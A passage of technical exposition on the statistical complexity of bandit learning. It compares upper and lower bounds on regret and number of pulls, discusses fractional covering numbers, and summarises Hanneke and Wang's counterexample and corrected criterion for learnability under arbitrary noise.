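The resulting upper and lower bounds on regret differ by a factor that reflects how hard the model is to estimate. For linear rewards, *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) attributes order $d/\varepsilon^2$ of the pulls to exploration and a further factor of $d$ to estimation. The coefficient's lower bound does not include this further factor. The paper adds a "fractional covering number", which measures how hard it is to estimate a near-optimal decision. This number characterises which stochastic bandit problems are learnable,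 again with an exponential gap between the upper and lower bounds on the number of pulls. If the class of models is convex, combining the fractional covering number with the coefficient gives bounds that match up to polynomial factors.

With arbitrary noise, the coefficient does not distinguish learnable classes from unlearnable ones. Hanneke and Wang compare the class of all reward functions on two arms with the class in which one real number has reward $1/2$ and all others have reward 0. A later version of the coefficient equals $1/2$ for both, although only the first is learnable. Arbitrary reward distributions are so hard to estimate that the information term rules out no function. Hanneke and Wang obtain a correct criterion by comparing mean rewards instead of whole distributions, and by replacing the expected loss with the probability of choosing an arm more than $\alpha$ worse than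 the best. For the tree with one arm per bucket, the modified coefficient also gives a nearly optimal bound on the number of pulls, polynomial in $\ln(1/\gamma)$.
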